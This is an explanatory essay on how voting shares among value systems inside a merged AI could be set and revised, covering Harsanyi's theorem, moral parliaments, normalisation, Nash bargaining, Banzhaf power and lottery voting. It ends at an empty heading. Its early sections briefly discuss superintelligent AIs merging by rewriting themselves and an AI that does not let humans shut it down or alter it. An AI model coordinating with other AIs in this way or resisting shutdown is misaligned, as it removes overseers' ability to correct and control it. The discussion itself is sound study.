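# Setting and revising the voting weights of value systems inside a merged AI

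## Background: several value systems, one AI

A designer can build an AI to pursue one set of values, or can give it several sets that compete for influence inside it. A value system is a set of preferences over outcomes that has some claim to representation, whether it comes from a moral theory, a people or an earlier AI. A merged AI acts for several value systems that could otherwise have been pursued separately. If it decides by internal bargaining and voting, somebody has to set each value system's share, which is its fraction of the total voting weight, and decide whether that share can change later. Somebody also has to choose a base, the quantity that determines the shares. The main candidates are the probability that a moral theory is correct, the number of people who hold the values, what each party contributed, and what each party could do outside the merger.

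### Why merge instead of compete

The usual case for merger starts from the damage fighting would do. In an essay that *values handshakes* quotes, Scott Alexander imagines an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meeting another that wants thumbtacks. War could destroy either of them. It would also use up resources, leave the winner vulnerable to a third party, and tempt the loser to destroy everything before it was defeated. If both can predict who would win, the war is also pointless. They could divide the universe, but Alexander thinks they would do better to rewrite themselves as a single AI. If the paperclip AI had a 60% chance of winning, the merged AI would want paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. It could put each resource to its best use and deal with outsiders as a single agent.

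*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* generalises the point by suggesting that AIs may be able to combine their utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes) far more easily than humans can make and enforce a deal. The nearest human counterpart is perhaps the dynastic marriage. The same post adds that an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it could probably not merge with one that does not, because the two would disagree about who may change the merged AI.

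Merger may not come so easily. Future AIs may have no explicit utility functions to combine, although they might still build a joint successor with compromise values. Trust is a harder problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that high stakes can put agents under extreme pressure to defect, and that agents able to make believable promises can also make believable threats.

Human owners could reach a merged AI more directly, by building only one AI to begin with. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) weighs the pros and cons of states developing artificial general intelligence jointly. The timing of an agreement would affect its terms. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that deals made before anyone knows who will be strong tend to reflect mutual benefit, while later deals reflect bargaining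 power.

### One fixed function

What should the joint machine maximise? The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem that leaves little room for choice. Suppose that each party ranks gambles by expected utility, the utility of every possible outcome multiplied by its probability and summed. Suppose that the AI does the same, and that it ranks one gamble above another whenever the first is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. If all of them also hold the same beliefs about the probabilities, the AI must act as if it maximised

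w1U1 + w2U2

where U1 and U2 are the parties' utility functions and w1 and w2 are fixed weights.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the weighted sum using an example with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each scores a banana 1 and a coconut 0. On the joint scale, a banana for each scores 1 and a coconut for each scores 0. Ann values an apple at a, and Bob values a strawberry at s. The argument compares two coin flips. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, while tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Both flips give Ann an even chance of the apple and Bob an even chance of the strawberry, so they are equally good for each person and must be equally good jointly. The joint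 value of the apple and strawberry together is therefore the value of the apple with a coconut for Bob plus the value of the strawberry with a coconut for Ann. The first value is aw, where w is the joint value of Ann having a banana and Bob a coconut. The second is sv, where v is the joint value of Bob having a banana and Ann a coconut, so the total is aw + sv.

This proof does not determine the weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) describes two players who are about to obtain a shared machine and bargain over the weights. The weights also mean little without the utility scales they apply to. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so doubling Ann's scores and halving Ann's weight changes nothing. Alexander's 60-40 mix is therefore not a definite agreement until the parties agree on how to measure a paperclip's worth to one against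 a thumbtack's worth to the other.

The assumption of shared beliefs also matters. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) study an agent whose principals want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no change to it could benefit one principal without harming another. They prove that when the principals' beliefs differ, such a policy generally needs weights that change as the agent makes observations.

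Even when the parties share the same beliefs, an AI that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities may not reflect the bargain they would strike. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about an AI that serves everyone, gives an example. One party gets a utility of 1 if at least 90 percent of the universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other cares in the same way about staples. If they fight, each has a 30 percent chance of success. A fair lottery between the two outcomes would give each an expected utility of 0.5, so both should accept it. But an AI that maximises w1U1 + w2U2 never strictly prefers the lottery to both of its possible outcomes. With unequal weights, it chooses the outcome favoured by the party with more weight, and with equal weights it is indifferent. The parties could solve this by tossing a coin first and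 building the winner's AI, though that AI would embody one side's wishes rather than the bargain.

### A parliament that goes on sitting

The alternative is to keep the value systems separate within the AI and base its decisions on all of them. In a moral parliament, delegates argue, bargain and vote, each on behalf of one value system. In software, each delegate would be a process within the AI.

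The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty in 2006 and worked it out with Toby Ord, according to *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), which gave the idea a formal treatment. Bostrom's blog post *Moral uncertainty* (2009) set out the basic design. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates trade support across issues and then vote. Bostrom offered this as a metaphor that seemed to get things "roughly right". To guard against majority rule, the delegates behave as if an option's chance of winning equalled its fraction of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins.

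This can give a different result from a weighted sum. In one example, theory 1 has a share of 60 percent, theory 2 has 40 percent, and they score three options as follows.

| Option | Score under theory 1 | Score under theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 10 |
| Z | 6 | 6 |

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted sum is 6.4 for X, 6.0 for Z and 4.6 for Y, so a maximiser picks X. In Bostrom's parliament, delegates who refuse to bargain expect a lottery with a 60 percent chance of X and a 40 percent chance of Y, which has an expected value of 6.4 for theory 1 and 4.6 for theory 2. If they instead agree that four-fifths of all delegates will vote for Z and the rest for X, the expected values rise to 6.8 and 5.0, and Z gets the most votes. The weighted sum would select Z only if theory 1's weight were between about 44 and 56 percent. Newberry and Ord use geometry to make the general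 point that a weighted sum tends to select extreme options and selects compromises only for a narrow range of weights.

The drawback of the parliament is that its choices can be inconsistent. Newberry and Ord show that when three theories have equal weight, majorities can prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A parliament that decides issues one at a time can also make a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. Harsanyi's assumptions rule out both results.

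A single function, however, fixes a great deal in advance. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that a single numerical reward treats all values as commensurable, and that most alignment methods treat preferences as static, though people revise them as they learn and reflect. A parliament can at least consider such changes while it is in session. Newberry and Ord largely avoid the question of when it should hold new elections, because they treat it as something an agent convenes for a given decision. A merged AI that acts for decades could not avoid the question this way.

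### Unsure which values are right, or divided over whose to serve

Bostrom's parliament is a way for one person or AI to decide how to act sensibly without knowing which moral theory is correct. Its delegates exist only as part of that reasoning. Critch and Russell's principals, by contrast, are people, companies or states. Each may be quite certain of its own values and wants the machine to serve them.

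Much of the AI literature uses the same mathematics for uncertainty about which moral theory is correct and for moral disagreement between people. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) use an agent's credence in a moral theory (its degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the theory is correct) as a proxy for the proportion of people who endorse it. They cite AI papers going back to 2017 that use moral uncertainty to combine the values of different social groups. The substitution matters in one of their examples, where a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that many diabetics will need if a military blockade continues. The robot lacks the time and computing power to forecast the blockade well, so Szabo and Modgil reduce the weight of the utilitarian verdict on the insulin, multiplying it by 0.1 in their illustration.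 They would let the rule-based verdict prevail even if most people were utilitarians.

It makes sense for a single uncertain agent to give a value system less weight when its calculations under that system are unreliable. But if the weights are meant to divide power among citizens, the same rule takes influence away from a majority because the robot's processor is too slow to calculate reliably under their values.

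Uncertainty and conflict call for different bases for the weights. Credence is the natural basis under uncertainty. A theory's popularity may be evidence that it is true, but a theory that nobody finds plausible is not wronged by getting no delegates. In a conflict, it is unclear whose credence to use, since each party can report a credence close to 1 in its own values and there is no neutral judge to correct it. Population, contribution and bargaining power then become candidates because they measure things about the parties themselves: how many people live by the values, what they put in, and how well they would do at the disagreement point, which is what each gets if the talks fail.

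Commenters on the Harsanyi post split along this line. One asks whether the AI's purpose is altruism or bargaining, and argues that anyone with the power to shut the project down must expect to be no worse off under it. Another replies that if a kidnapper has enslaved somebody, a rule that nobody may lose would protect the kidnapper and leave the victim enslaved. Both are right, but about different situations. An agent trying to find out what is good has no reason to compensate the kidnapper, while parties who need the kidnapper's agreement may have to.

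Another difference is whether the participants can be deceived. Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates never learn that the lottery is fictitious, and they concede that members of a real parliament would notice. States that had paid for a merged AI and inspected its code would also notice.

### Evidence about a machine nobody has built

No merged AI of this kind exists. *values handshakes* calls the merger of superintelligences a proposed form of trade. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to AI alignment, but they are still suggesting ways to develop and test it. Ideas about how such an AI should weight its members therefore have to come from related fields. Theorems like Harsanyi's are certain given their assumptions. Moral philosophy offers arguments about what makes a good claim to representation. Research on pluralistic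 alignment, which tries to make AI respect a range of human values, has methods for eliciting and combining people's preferences. Human assemblies and companies have changed the weight of their members' votes, and those members could object, unlike the delegates a philosopher imagines.

Researchers have also run small simulations with language models, which give a reason to doubt that shares alone determine decisions. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, set six AI personas to debate a medical dilemma, then replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist with a Kantian and a legal adviser. The four remaining personas changed their final positions, although the facts of the case stayed the same. With only two debates, this is more a demonstration than a measurement. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that after six rounds of discussion, groups of copies approved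 of breaking moral norms more readily than a single copy did. No allocation of shares could explain this effect, because the members of each group were identical.

### Three value systems

Suppose the designers of a merged AI have a credence of 50 percent in value system A, 30 percent in B and 20 percent in C. C has the most adherents, followed by B and then A.

| Value system | Credence | Population | Share if credence is the base | Share if population is the base |
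|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 million | 50% | 10% |
| B | 0.3 | 30 million | 30% | 30% |
| C | 0.2 | 60 million | 20% | 60% |

In a parliament of 100 seats, with shares rounded to whole delegates, a simple majority takes 51 votes. If seats are based on credence, A has 50. It needs one more vote to pass any motion, and B and C together cannot outvote it. A rise of one percentage point in the designers' credence in A would give it complete control. If seats are based on population, C has 60 and already has complete control. B has 30 seats in both cases, but its votes can affect the outcome only when seats are based on credence, where they can give A a majority.

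## What a share of the vote buys

The decision rule also affects what value system B can do with its 30 seats. Let w1, w2 and so on be the shares, which add up to 1, and let U1, U2 and so on be the expected utility of an option under each value system. Four rules use the shares in different ways.

| Decision rule | What a share is | How the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A coefficient | Pick the option with the highest w1U1 + w2U2 + ... |
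| Nash product | An exponent | Pick the option or lottery with the highest (U1 − d1)^w1 × (U2 − d2)^w2 × ..., where d1 and d2 are the utilities at the disagreement point |
| Majority vote | A block of votes | Pass a motion if the shares in favour add up to more than 1/2 |
| Proportional chances | A chance of deciding | Draw the winner at random, with each option's probability equal to the total share voting for it |

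### A coefficient in a sum

A coefficient multiplies a utility, so its effect depends on the utility's units. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) illustrates the problem with two moral theories, one that ranks outcomes by average wellbeing and one that ranks them by total wellbeing. Suppose the designers treat the stakes as equal under both theories in a world with one inhabitant. In a world of billions, far more is then at stake under the total theory, so it decides almost every question about population size, even if the designers think the average theory is much more likely to be true. If they instead treat the stakes as equal at some gigantic population, the average theory decides almost everything, even though the shares are the same.

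The article's remedy is normalisation, which rescales each theory's scores so that some measure of their spread is equal across theories. The aim is "equal say", meaning that theories with equal credence should have equal influence. Range normalisation sets every theory's worst option to 0 and its best to 1:

(score − worst score) / (best score − worst score)

Variance normalisation measures each score in standard deviations, the usual statistical measure of how far scores lie from their mean:

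(score − mean score) / standard deviation

Range normalisation can go badly wrong, though it looks fair. In the article's example, Sophie has 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1 percent credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the absolutist scale as ten billion lives of agony on the utilitarian scale, so Sophie must not lie, and this would be true even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001 percent.

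The absolutist theory sorts nearly all options into two groups, permitted and forbidden, so an everyday choice can span its whole range. If a theory scores half of 100 options 0 and the other half 1, its standard deviation is 0.5 and the gap between the groups is 2 standard deviations. If another theory scores one option 0, one option 1 and the other 98 options 0.5, its standard deviation is about 0.07 and its full range is about 14 standard deviations. Range normalisation gives the two gaps equal weight, while variance normalisation gives the gap between the second theory's two rare extremes about seven times as much weight as the first theory's gap.

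The article gives two more formal arguments for variance. The first measures a theory's influence by how far its scores are from a flat list in which every option scores the same. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation. The second is based on how much a little extra credence in a theory would improve the outcome by that theory's own standard, and natural assumptions again lead to variance. Other assumptions can support other methods. For example, if distance means the largest gap between two scores, the first argument supports range normalisation.

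Both methods also depend on which options go into the calculation. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a grant-maker who receives four applications and is unsure whether to count the welfare of all sentient animals or only that of humans.

| Application | Score if all animals count | Score if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
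| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

With equal weights and range normalisation, adding the rat experiments changes the winner, even though they are not a serious contender under either theory. Among the first three applications, disease eradication wins with 0.70 and the other two score 0.50. With the rat experiments included, cash transfers beat disease eradication by 0.93 to 0.91. The reversal happens because they stretch the all-animals range from 10 points to 70, which cuts that theory's influence to a seventh of what it was. In a merged AI, a delegate who could add motions to the agenda could weaken a rival, without changing its share of the vote, by proposing something that horrified it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only across Pareto-optimal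 options, which would prevent this.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* would measure the spread of each theory's scores across all the decisions an agent might face, rather than within each decision. If the AI normalises each decision separately, it can choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Every decision also has the same stakes for every theory, so a small lie could never matter more to a Kantian than to a utilitarian. But to use the paper's method, somebody would have to estimate the spread of scores over every decision the AI might face.

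Delegates could also lie about their scores. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every normalisation that always yields Pareto-optimal choices without making anyone a dictator is vulnerable to this. Suppose that, in Bostrom's example with options X, Y and Z, theory 1 has a weight of 0.52 and scores are normalised by range. The compromise Z wins with 0.56, ahead of theory 1's favourite, X, with 0.52. If theory 1's delegates report that Z is as bad as their worst option, Z falls to 0.27 and X wins, just as it would if theory 1 had a large enough share of the vote.

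### Coefficients in trained language models

Developers already use weighted sums when they train language models on several rewards (numerical scores for qualities such as helpfulness and safety). Their experience suggests that the weights are a poor guide to the resulting behaviour. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of models that would do nearly as well as a separate model for every possible weighting. On HelpSteer, a dataset of prompts and rated answers, five models were enough to cover a grid of 14,911 weightings within their chosen tolerances. In another test, they asked models whether it was wrong to kill rabbits for fun. A model with two equally weighted rewards gave nearly the same answer as one with all the weight on a single reward, while weights of about 0.70 and 0.30 produced an answer unlike those at either extreme.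 That is only one prompt, but the HelpSteer result shows more generally that large changes in the weights may have little effect on the rewards a model can achieve. Parties bargaining over weights would therefore benefit from comparing the models that result.

Liu, Dong and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) describe a different obstacle in *GDPO*. When one goal is much easier to achieve than another, a model in training often concentrates on the easy goal, and even a large extra weight on the hard goal may not correct this. Part of their solution resembles variance normalisation. A common training method adds up the rewards for each answer and then standardises the totals within a group of answers to the same question. If the group has two answers and one fails completely, the other gets the same credit whether it meets one goal or both. Liu and colleagues standardise each reward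 before adding, so that meeting both goals earns twice as much credit as meeting one. They also tried rewarding the easy goal only once the hard goal had passed a threshold. This worked better than raising the hard goal's weight, and smaller adjustments to the weights then had more of their intended effect. By analogy, a value system whose goals are easy to satisfy might get more influence from a given coefficient than one whose goals are hard.

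### An exponent in the Nash product

The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. In the asymmetric version, each gain has its own exponent:

(U1 − d1)^w1 × (U2 − d2)^w2

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use credences as the exponents. This removes the problem of units, because doubling the scale of U1 multiplies the product by the same number for every option and leaves the ranking unchanged. Listing a theory once with a credence of 0.4 also gives the same result as listing two identical copies with 0.2 each, since the exponents add. But the designers have to specify a disagreement point, which can shift the outcome as much as the shares do.

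Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising

w1 log(U1 − d1) + w2 log(U2 − d2)

so the rule is a weighted sum after all, but a sum of logarithms. Raising a party's gain from 0.1 to 0.2 counts for as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8. An option that leaves any party with no gain at all has a product of zero. Even a small share therefore gives some protection against getting nothing.

How much an exponent is worth also depends on whether the AI makes its decisions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine that Jenny is split evenly between two theories and faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give money to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. Theory 1 slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Theory 2 slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes killing.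 If Jenny takes the choices separately, maximising the Nash product means tossing a coin for each. If she takes them together, it means letting the two die and giving the money to reduce extinction risk, so each theory prevails where it has more at stake. On the paper's numbers, the pair of coin tosses is worth 0 on average to each theory, and the combined choice is worth 9 to each. A merged AI that voted on motions one by one would therefore lose much of what its members could gain from their shares of the vote.

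Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this dependence on packaging a drawback of the Nash product. They also object that, when the theories value money linearly, the Nash product gives the same score to splitting a charitable budget and to tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it. They tentatively conclude that a weighted sum with some normalisation is better. Their argument is persuasive for one person who is unsure what is right, but less so when the parties can refuse to join, since a party that expects to gain nothing from a weighted sum has no reason to agree to it.

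### A block of votes

Under majority rule a share matters only when it turns a losing side into a winning one. The Banzhaf index, also known as the Penrose-Banzhaf index, measures how often this happens. For each party, list every combination of the other parties that might vote yes, and count the combinations that lose without the party and win with it. These are the party's swings. Then

Banzhaf index = the party's swings / all parties' swings added together

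With the credence shares from the last example, A has 50 seats, B has 30 and C has 20, and a motion needs 51 votes to pass. A has three swings, because its yes vote turns defeat into victory when only B votes yes, when only C does, and when both do. B and C have only 50 votes between them, so they can't pass a motion without A. They have one swing each, when A votes yes and the other votes no. The indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, so B has the same power as C despite having 50% more seats.

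| Seats of A, B and C | Swings | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | 3, 1, 1 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| 45, 35, 20 | 2, 2, 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 49, 49, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 10, 30, 60 | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 1 |

In *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2020) distinguish proportional representation from proportional power, pointing out that a party with 49 percent has no power when there is only one other party. With three parties holding 49, 49 and 2 seats, the smallest is as powerful as the other two. A party's power can also change while its share stays the same. When five seats move from party A to party B, party C's power rises from 1/5 to 1/3.

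Governments have made this mistake in a treaty. From 1958 to 1972, West Germany, France and Italy each had four votes in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, Belgium and the Netherlands each had two, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could decide the result only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. Luxembourg therefore had a Banzhaf index of zero, even though it had a quarter as many votes as West Germany. Belgium had half as many votes as West Germany, but its Banzhaf index was three-fifths of West Germany's.

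*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) adds two qualifications. When the Council acted without a Commission proposal, at least four of the six states also had to agree. West Germany, France and Italy then had enough votes between them but still needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg. Luxembourg belonged to a close union with Belgium and the Netherlands. If the three had settled their position by an internal majority and cast their five votes together, each would have been decisive half as often as a large country. So a second approval requirement or a pact between small parties can restore their power without changing the weights.

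The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is a limitation when the voters are moral theories. Two varieties of utilitarianism would vote together far more often than this assumption implies, and a party that always agrees with the majority gets the outcomes it wants without needing to cast the deciding vote. The index is most useful for identifying parties whose votes can never change the outcome.

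Rounding can also change how much power a value system has. Suppose A has a share of 50.4 percent, B has 29.8 and C has 19.8. In a parliament of 100, these shares round to 50, 30 and 20 delegates, and A loses the absolute majority its exact share would have given it. Ten variants of one theory with 0.4 percent each would get no delegates, though their combined share is worth four. Newberry and Ord note that a larger parliament can represent any set of fractional credences exactly. Software could also give each value system a single delegate whose vote is weighted by its exact share.

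### A chance of deciding

Proportional chances voting makes influence match shares. Each delegate casts one vote, and the AI draws the winning option at random:

probability of an option = votes for it / all votes cast

Without any bargaining, B's 30 seats give its favourite option a 30 percent chance, whether the other 70 belong mostly to A or mostly to C. Each extra seat adds one percentage point, so a small revision never hands over complete control. Newberry and Ord favour the method because it also encourages compromise. Even a delegation with a large majority would like to remove the options it dreads from the draw, and it can do so only by offering their supporters something better.

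The rule is also hard to manipulate. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) studies the version without bargaining, known as random dictatorship, in which everyone votes for a favourite and one vote drawn at random decides the outcome. Voters cannot gain by misreporting their preferences. But an option that more than half of them put first can still lose, and random dictatorship fails one of the paper's tests of efficiency.

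Deciding by lottery has a serious drawback when decisions are irreversible. A value system with a 2 percent share that never compromises has about a 64 percent chance of winning at least one of 50 separate draws, and one win could be enough to cause a catastrophe. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) observes that random dictatorship leaves the result to chance in almost all elections, and that lotteries are easier to accept for small, recurring decisions, such as where a group should hold its next meeting. Over many draws, a party's luck evens out. In Newberry and Ord's proposal, the delegates wrongly believe that a lottery will decide the outcome. This would avoid the danger, but only as long as they kept believing it.

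Heitzig and Simmons simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions to estimate how much satisfaction voters typically lose when chance replaces majority rule. They scored each voter's satisfaction from 0 percent for the least-preferred option to 100 percent for the favourite. Four common majoritarian methods averaged about 67 percent, and drawing a ballot at random averaged 57 percent. Two methods that use chance but reward compromise averaged 61 percent. One of them, the Nash Lottery, chooses the probabilities of the options to maximise a Nash product in which every voter has an equal exponent.

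In the other, MaxParC, each voter states how much opposition to an option they would tolerate and still approve it. For instance, a voter might approve an option if fewer than 30 percent of voters do not. The system works out which options each voter approves, draws one voter's ballot, and, from the options that voter approves, picks the one with the most approval overall. By the usual statistical measure, MaxParC produced about 60 percent as much randomness as drawing a ballot alone.

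Proportional power lowered average satisfaction by about 6 points when the method rewarded compromise and by 10 when it did not. Heitzig and Simmons consider this loss small compared with the inequality that majority methods produce. But in a typical simulated decision, most voters preferred the majoritarian result. A value system that expected to hold a majority would have the same reason to resist proportional power.

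### One choice under all four rules

An example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt allows a direct comparison of the rules. Two value systems face three options with utilities of (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), where the first number in each pair is for the first value system. The disagreement point is (0, 0). The table's columns for majority voting and proportional chances assume that the delegates make no deals.

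| Share of the first value system | Majority vote | Weighted sum | Nash product | Proportional chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | (0, 1) | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.45, 0.55) |
| 0.60 | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.60, 0.40) |
| 0.69 | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.69, 0.31) |
| 0.71 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.68) | (0.71, 0.29) |
| 0.80 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.80, 0.47) | (0.80, 0.20) |

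When the first value system's weight, w, is between 0.3 and 0.7, both the weighted sum and the Nash product select the compromise. The weighted sum scores the compromise at 0.7 and the extreme options at w and 1 − w, so an extreme wins only when the value system that favors it has more than 0.7 of the weight. Past that point the two rules select different outcomes. When w is 0.8, the weighted sum selects (1, 0), which gives the second value system nothing. The Nash product selects a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the compromise and a one-third chance of (1, 0), which is worth 0.8 to the first value system and about 0.47 to the second.

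Raising the first value system's weight from 0.69 to 0.71 would therefore reduce the second's payoff by 0.7 under the weighted sum and by about 0.02 under the Nash product. Raising it from 0.45 to 0.60 would not change the second's payoff under either rule, but in a majority vote without deals the second would lose everything. If the delegates in a proportional chances parliament could bargain, they would also agree on the compromise throughout the middle range, because 0.7 is more than either side could expect from the draw.

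The width of the safe range depends on the quality of the compromise. A compromise worth z to each side survives any share between 1 − z and z. One worth 0.9 would survive shares from 10 to 90 percent, while one worth 0.5 would have no safe range. In Bostrom's example, Z is worth about 0.56 once the scores run from 0 to 1, so it loses under the weighted sum at 56 percent. At 60 percent, with each theory's worst score as the disagreement point, the Nash product would still give Z a 90 percent chance. Good compromises thus make reweighting matter less, and designers who expect a dispute over shares might ease it more by looking for better options than by refining the shares.

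### Flat frontiers

Sometimes no such compromise exists. Suppose two parties are dividing a stock of resources and each values every unit equally. On a graph with one party's utility on each axis, the Pareto frontier is flat, a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Maximizing a weighted sum with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives everything to the first party. With equal weights, every division scores 0.5. No pair of weights therefore singles out the division (0.6, 0.4). If paperclips and thumbtacks use the same materials and each AI wants as many as possible, Alexander's merged AI with 60-40 weights would make only paperclips.

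This can prevent a merger. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) considers a case like the earlier one of paperclips and staples. A merged AI that maximised the sum of the two utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if only slightly, so the AI with the less likely goal would refuse to join. Dai concludes that two rational AIs may be able to agree only on a successor that is irrational under standard decision theory.

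Averaging beliefs can cause a similar failure. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90 percent sure of a different combination. The contents are worth 3 to each AI, and an attempt costs a dollar that would be worth 2 if spent elsewhere. Alone, each AI would try its own combination, because the attempt has an expected value of 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance, value an attempt at 1.35, and leave the safe shut. Both AIs would foresee this and stay separate.

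A participant in later online discussions of merger generalised the coin toss that could settle the paperclips-and-staples case. The parties would bargain over a probability distribution of weights, draw one set of weights from it, and build an AI that maximised the sum with those weights. To reach (0.6, 0.4) in expectation, they could set a 60 percent chance of weights that favour the first party and a 40 percent chance of weights that favour the second. The finished AI would satisfy standard decision theory because the only lottery would take place before it existed.

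The Nash product reaches the same expected result directly, because on a straight frontier its solution gives each party a utility equal to its share. Proportional chances voting also reaches it, by holding a new draw for every decision. If the parties draw the weights only once, the loser may end up with an AI that does nothing for it, and so has a strong reason to back out after seeing the result. If the parliament instead draws for each decision, a party with a 40 percent share can expect to win about two decisions in five, and it keeps a share that a later revision could raise or cut.

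## Shares set by credence

Any rule that turns shares into decisions needs the shares as an input. Newberry and Ord set each moral theory's share equal to an agent's credence in it, so in a parliament of 100 delegates, a theory gets one delegate for each percentage point of credence.

### Kira's dinner

In the worked example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry at a restaurant. She would enjoy the pork pie most and the curry least. She has some credence in each of four views. Human Welfare is a utilitarian theory on which only human wellbeing matters. Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs but treats clams as negligible, and Animal Welfare counts clams too. No Pork is an absolute ban on eating pork.

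| Dish | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Credence that the dish is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible | 50% |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible | 30% |

If Kira follows the theory she finds most credible, she orders the pork pie, although she thinks it 60 percent likely to be wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, but ignores how serious a mistake would be.

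In the parliament, the four views have 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates, who bargain believing that proportional chances voting will decide the outcome. Sixty delegates firmly oppose the pork pie. The ten from Animal Welfare object about as strongly to the clams, and nobody objects strongly to the curry. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly order the curry, though they admit the example has too little detail for a formal verdict.

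Bargaining over this one meal would probably not lead to the curry. Human Welfare ranks the curry last, so its 40 delegates would do at least as well from any lottery over the three dishes as from a deal that made the curry certain. Vertebrate Welfare also prefers the linguine to the curry. Both would want something in return for supporting the curry, such as votes on another motion, and Newberry and Ord allow such trades. The curry therefore wins only if the delegates are also voting on other motions.

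### Splitting a theory into variants

Following the most credible theory ignores the stakes, but its worse fault is that the result depends on how finely theories are divided. Suppose someone has 90 percent credence in utilitarianism and 10 percent in egoism, then notices that utilitarianism comes in ten equally plausible varieties. Each variety now has 9 percent, so egoism is the most credible theory, and the rule recommends acts that the person is 90 percent sure are wrong. In a parliament of 100 delegates, the ten varieties would have nine delegates each and would still cast 90 votes together where they agree.

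The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman tried to repair the favourite-theory rule by counting two theories as one whenever the agent is certain that they never imply different choices. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply with the case of Tracy, who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so she has 1 percent credence in each of 98 versions. These versions imply different choices in a few rare cases, so the repaired rule counts them separately. Tracy has 2 percent credence in utilitarianism, so under the rule she should act as a utilitarian, even when all 98 versions of prioritarianism imply that she shouldn't.

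Robustness to splitting matters more in a merger than in one person's deliberation because a party could split itself on purpose. Allocating seats in proportion to credence removes the advantage of splitting only if someone first assigns a credence to the whole family of views and then divides it among the variants. If designers instead gave equal credence to every value system on a list, a party could gain seats by registering as several variants. With two parties on the list, each would have half the seats, but if one registered as three variants, it would have three-quarters.

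Splitting a theory into copies can also increase its influence in a Nash bargaining product if the exponents are equal. It makes no difference if the exponents are credences, as the last section explained. Suppose two theories are dividing a gain that each values in direct proportion to its part. If each theory has one factor in the product, each gets half. If the second theory enters as two identical copies, the product becomes g × (1 − g)², where g is the first theory's part, and it is largest when g is a third. The second theory's part rises from a half to two-thirds, although no credence has changed.

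### Whether stakes should count

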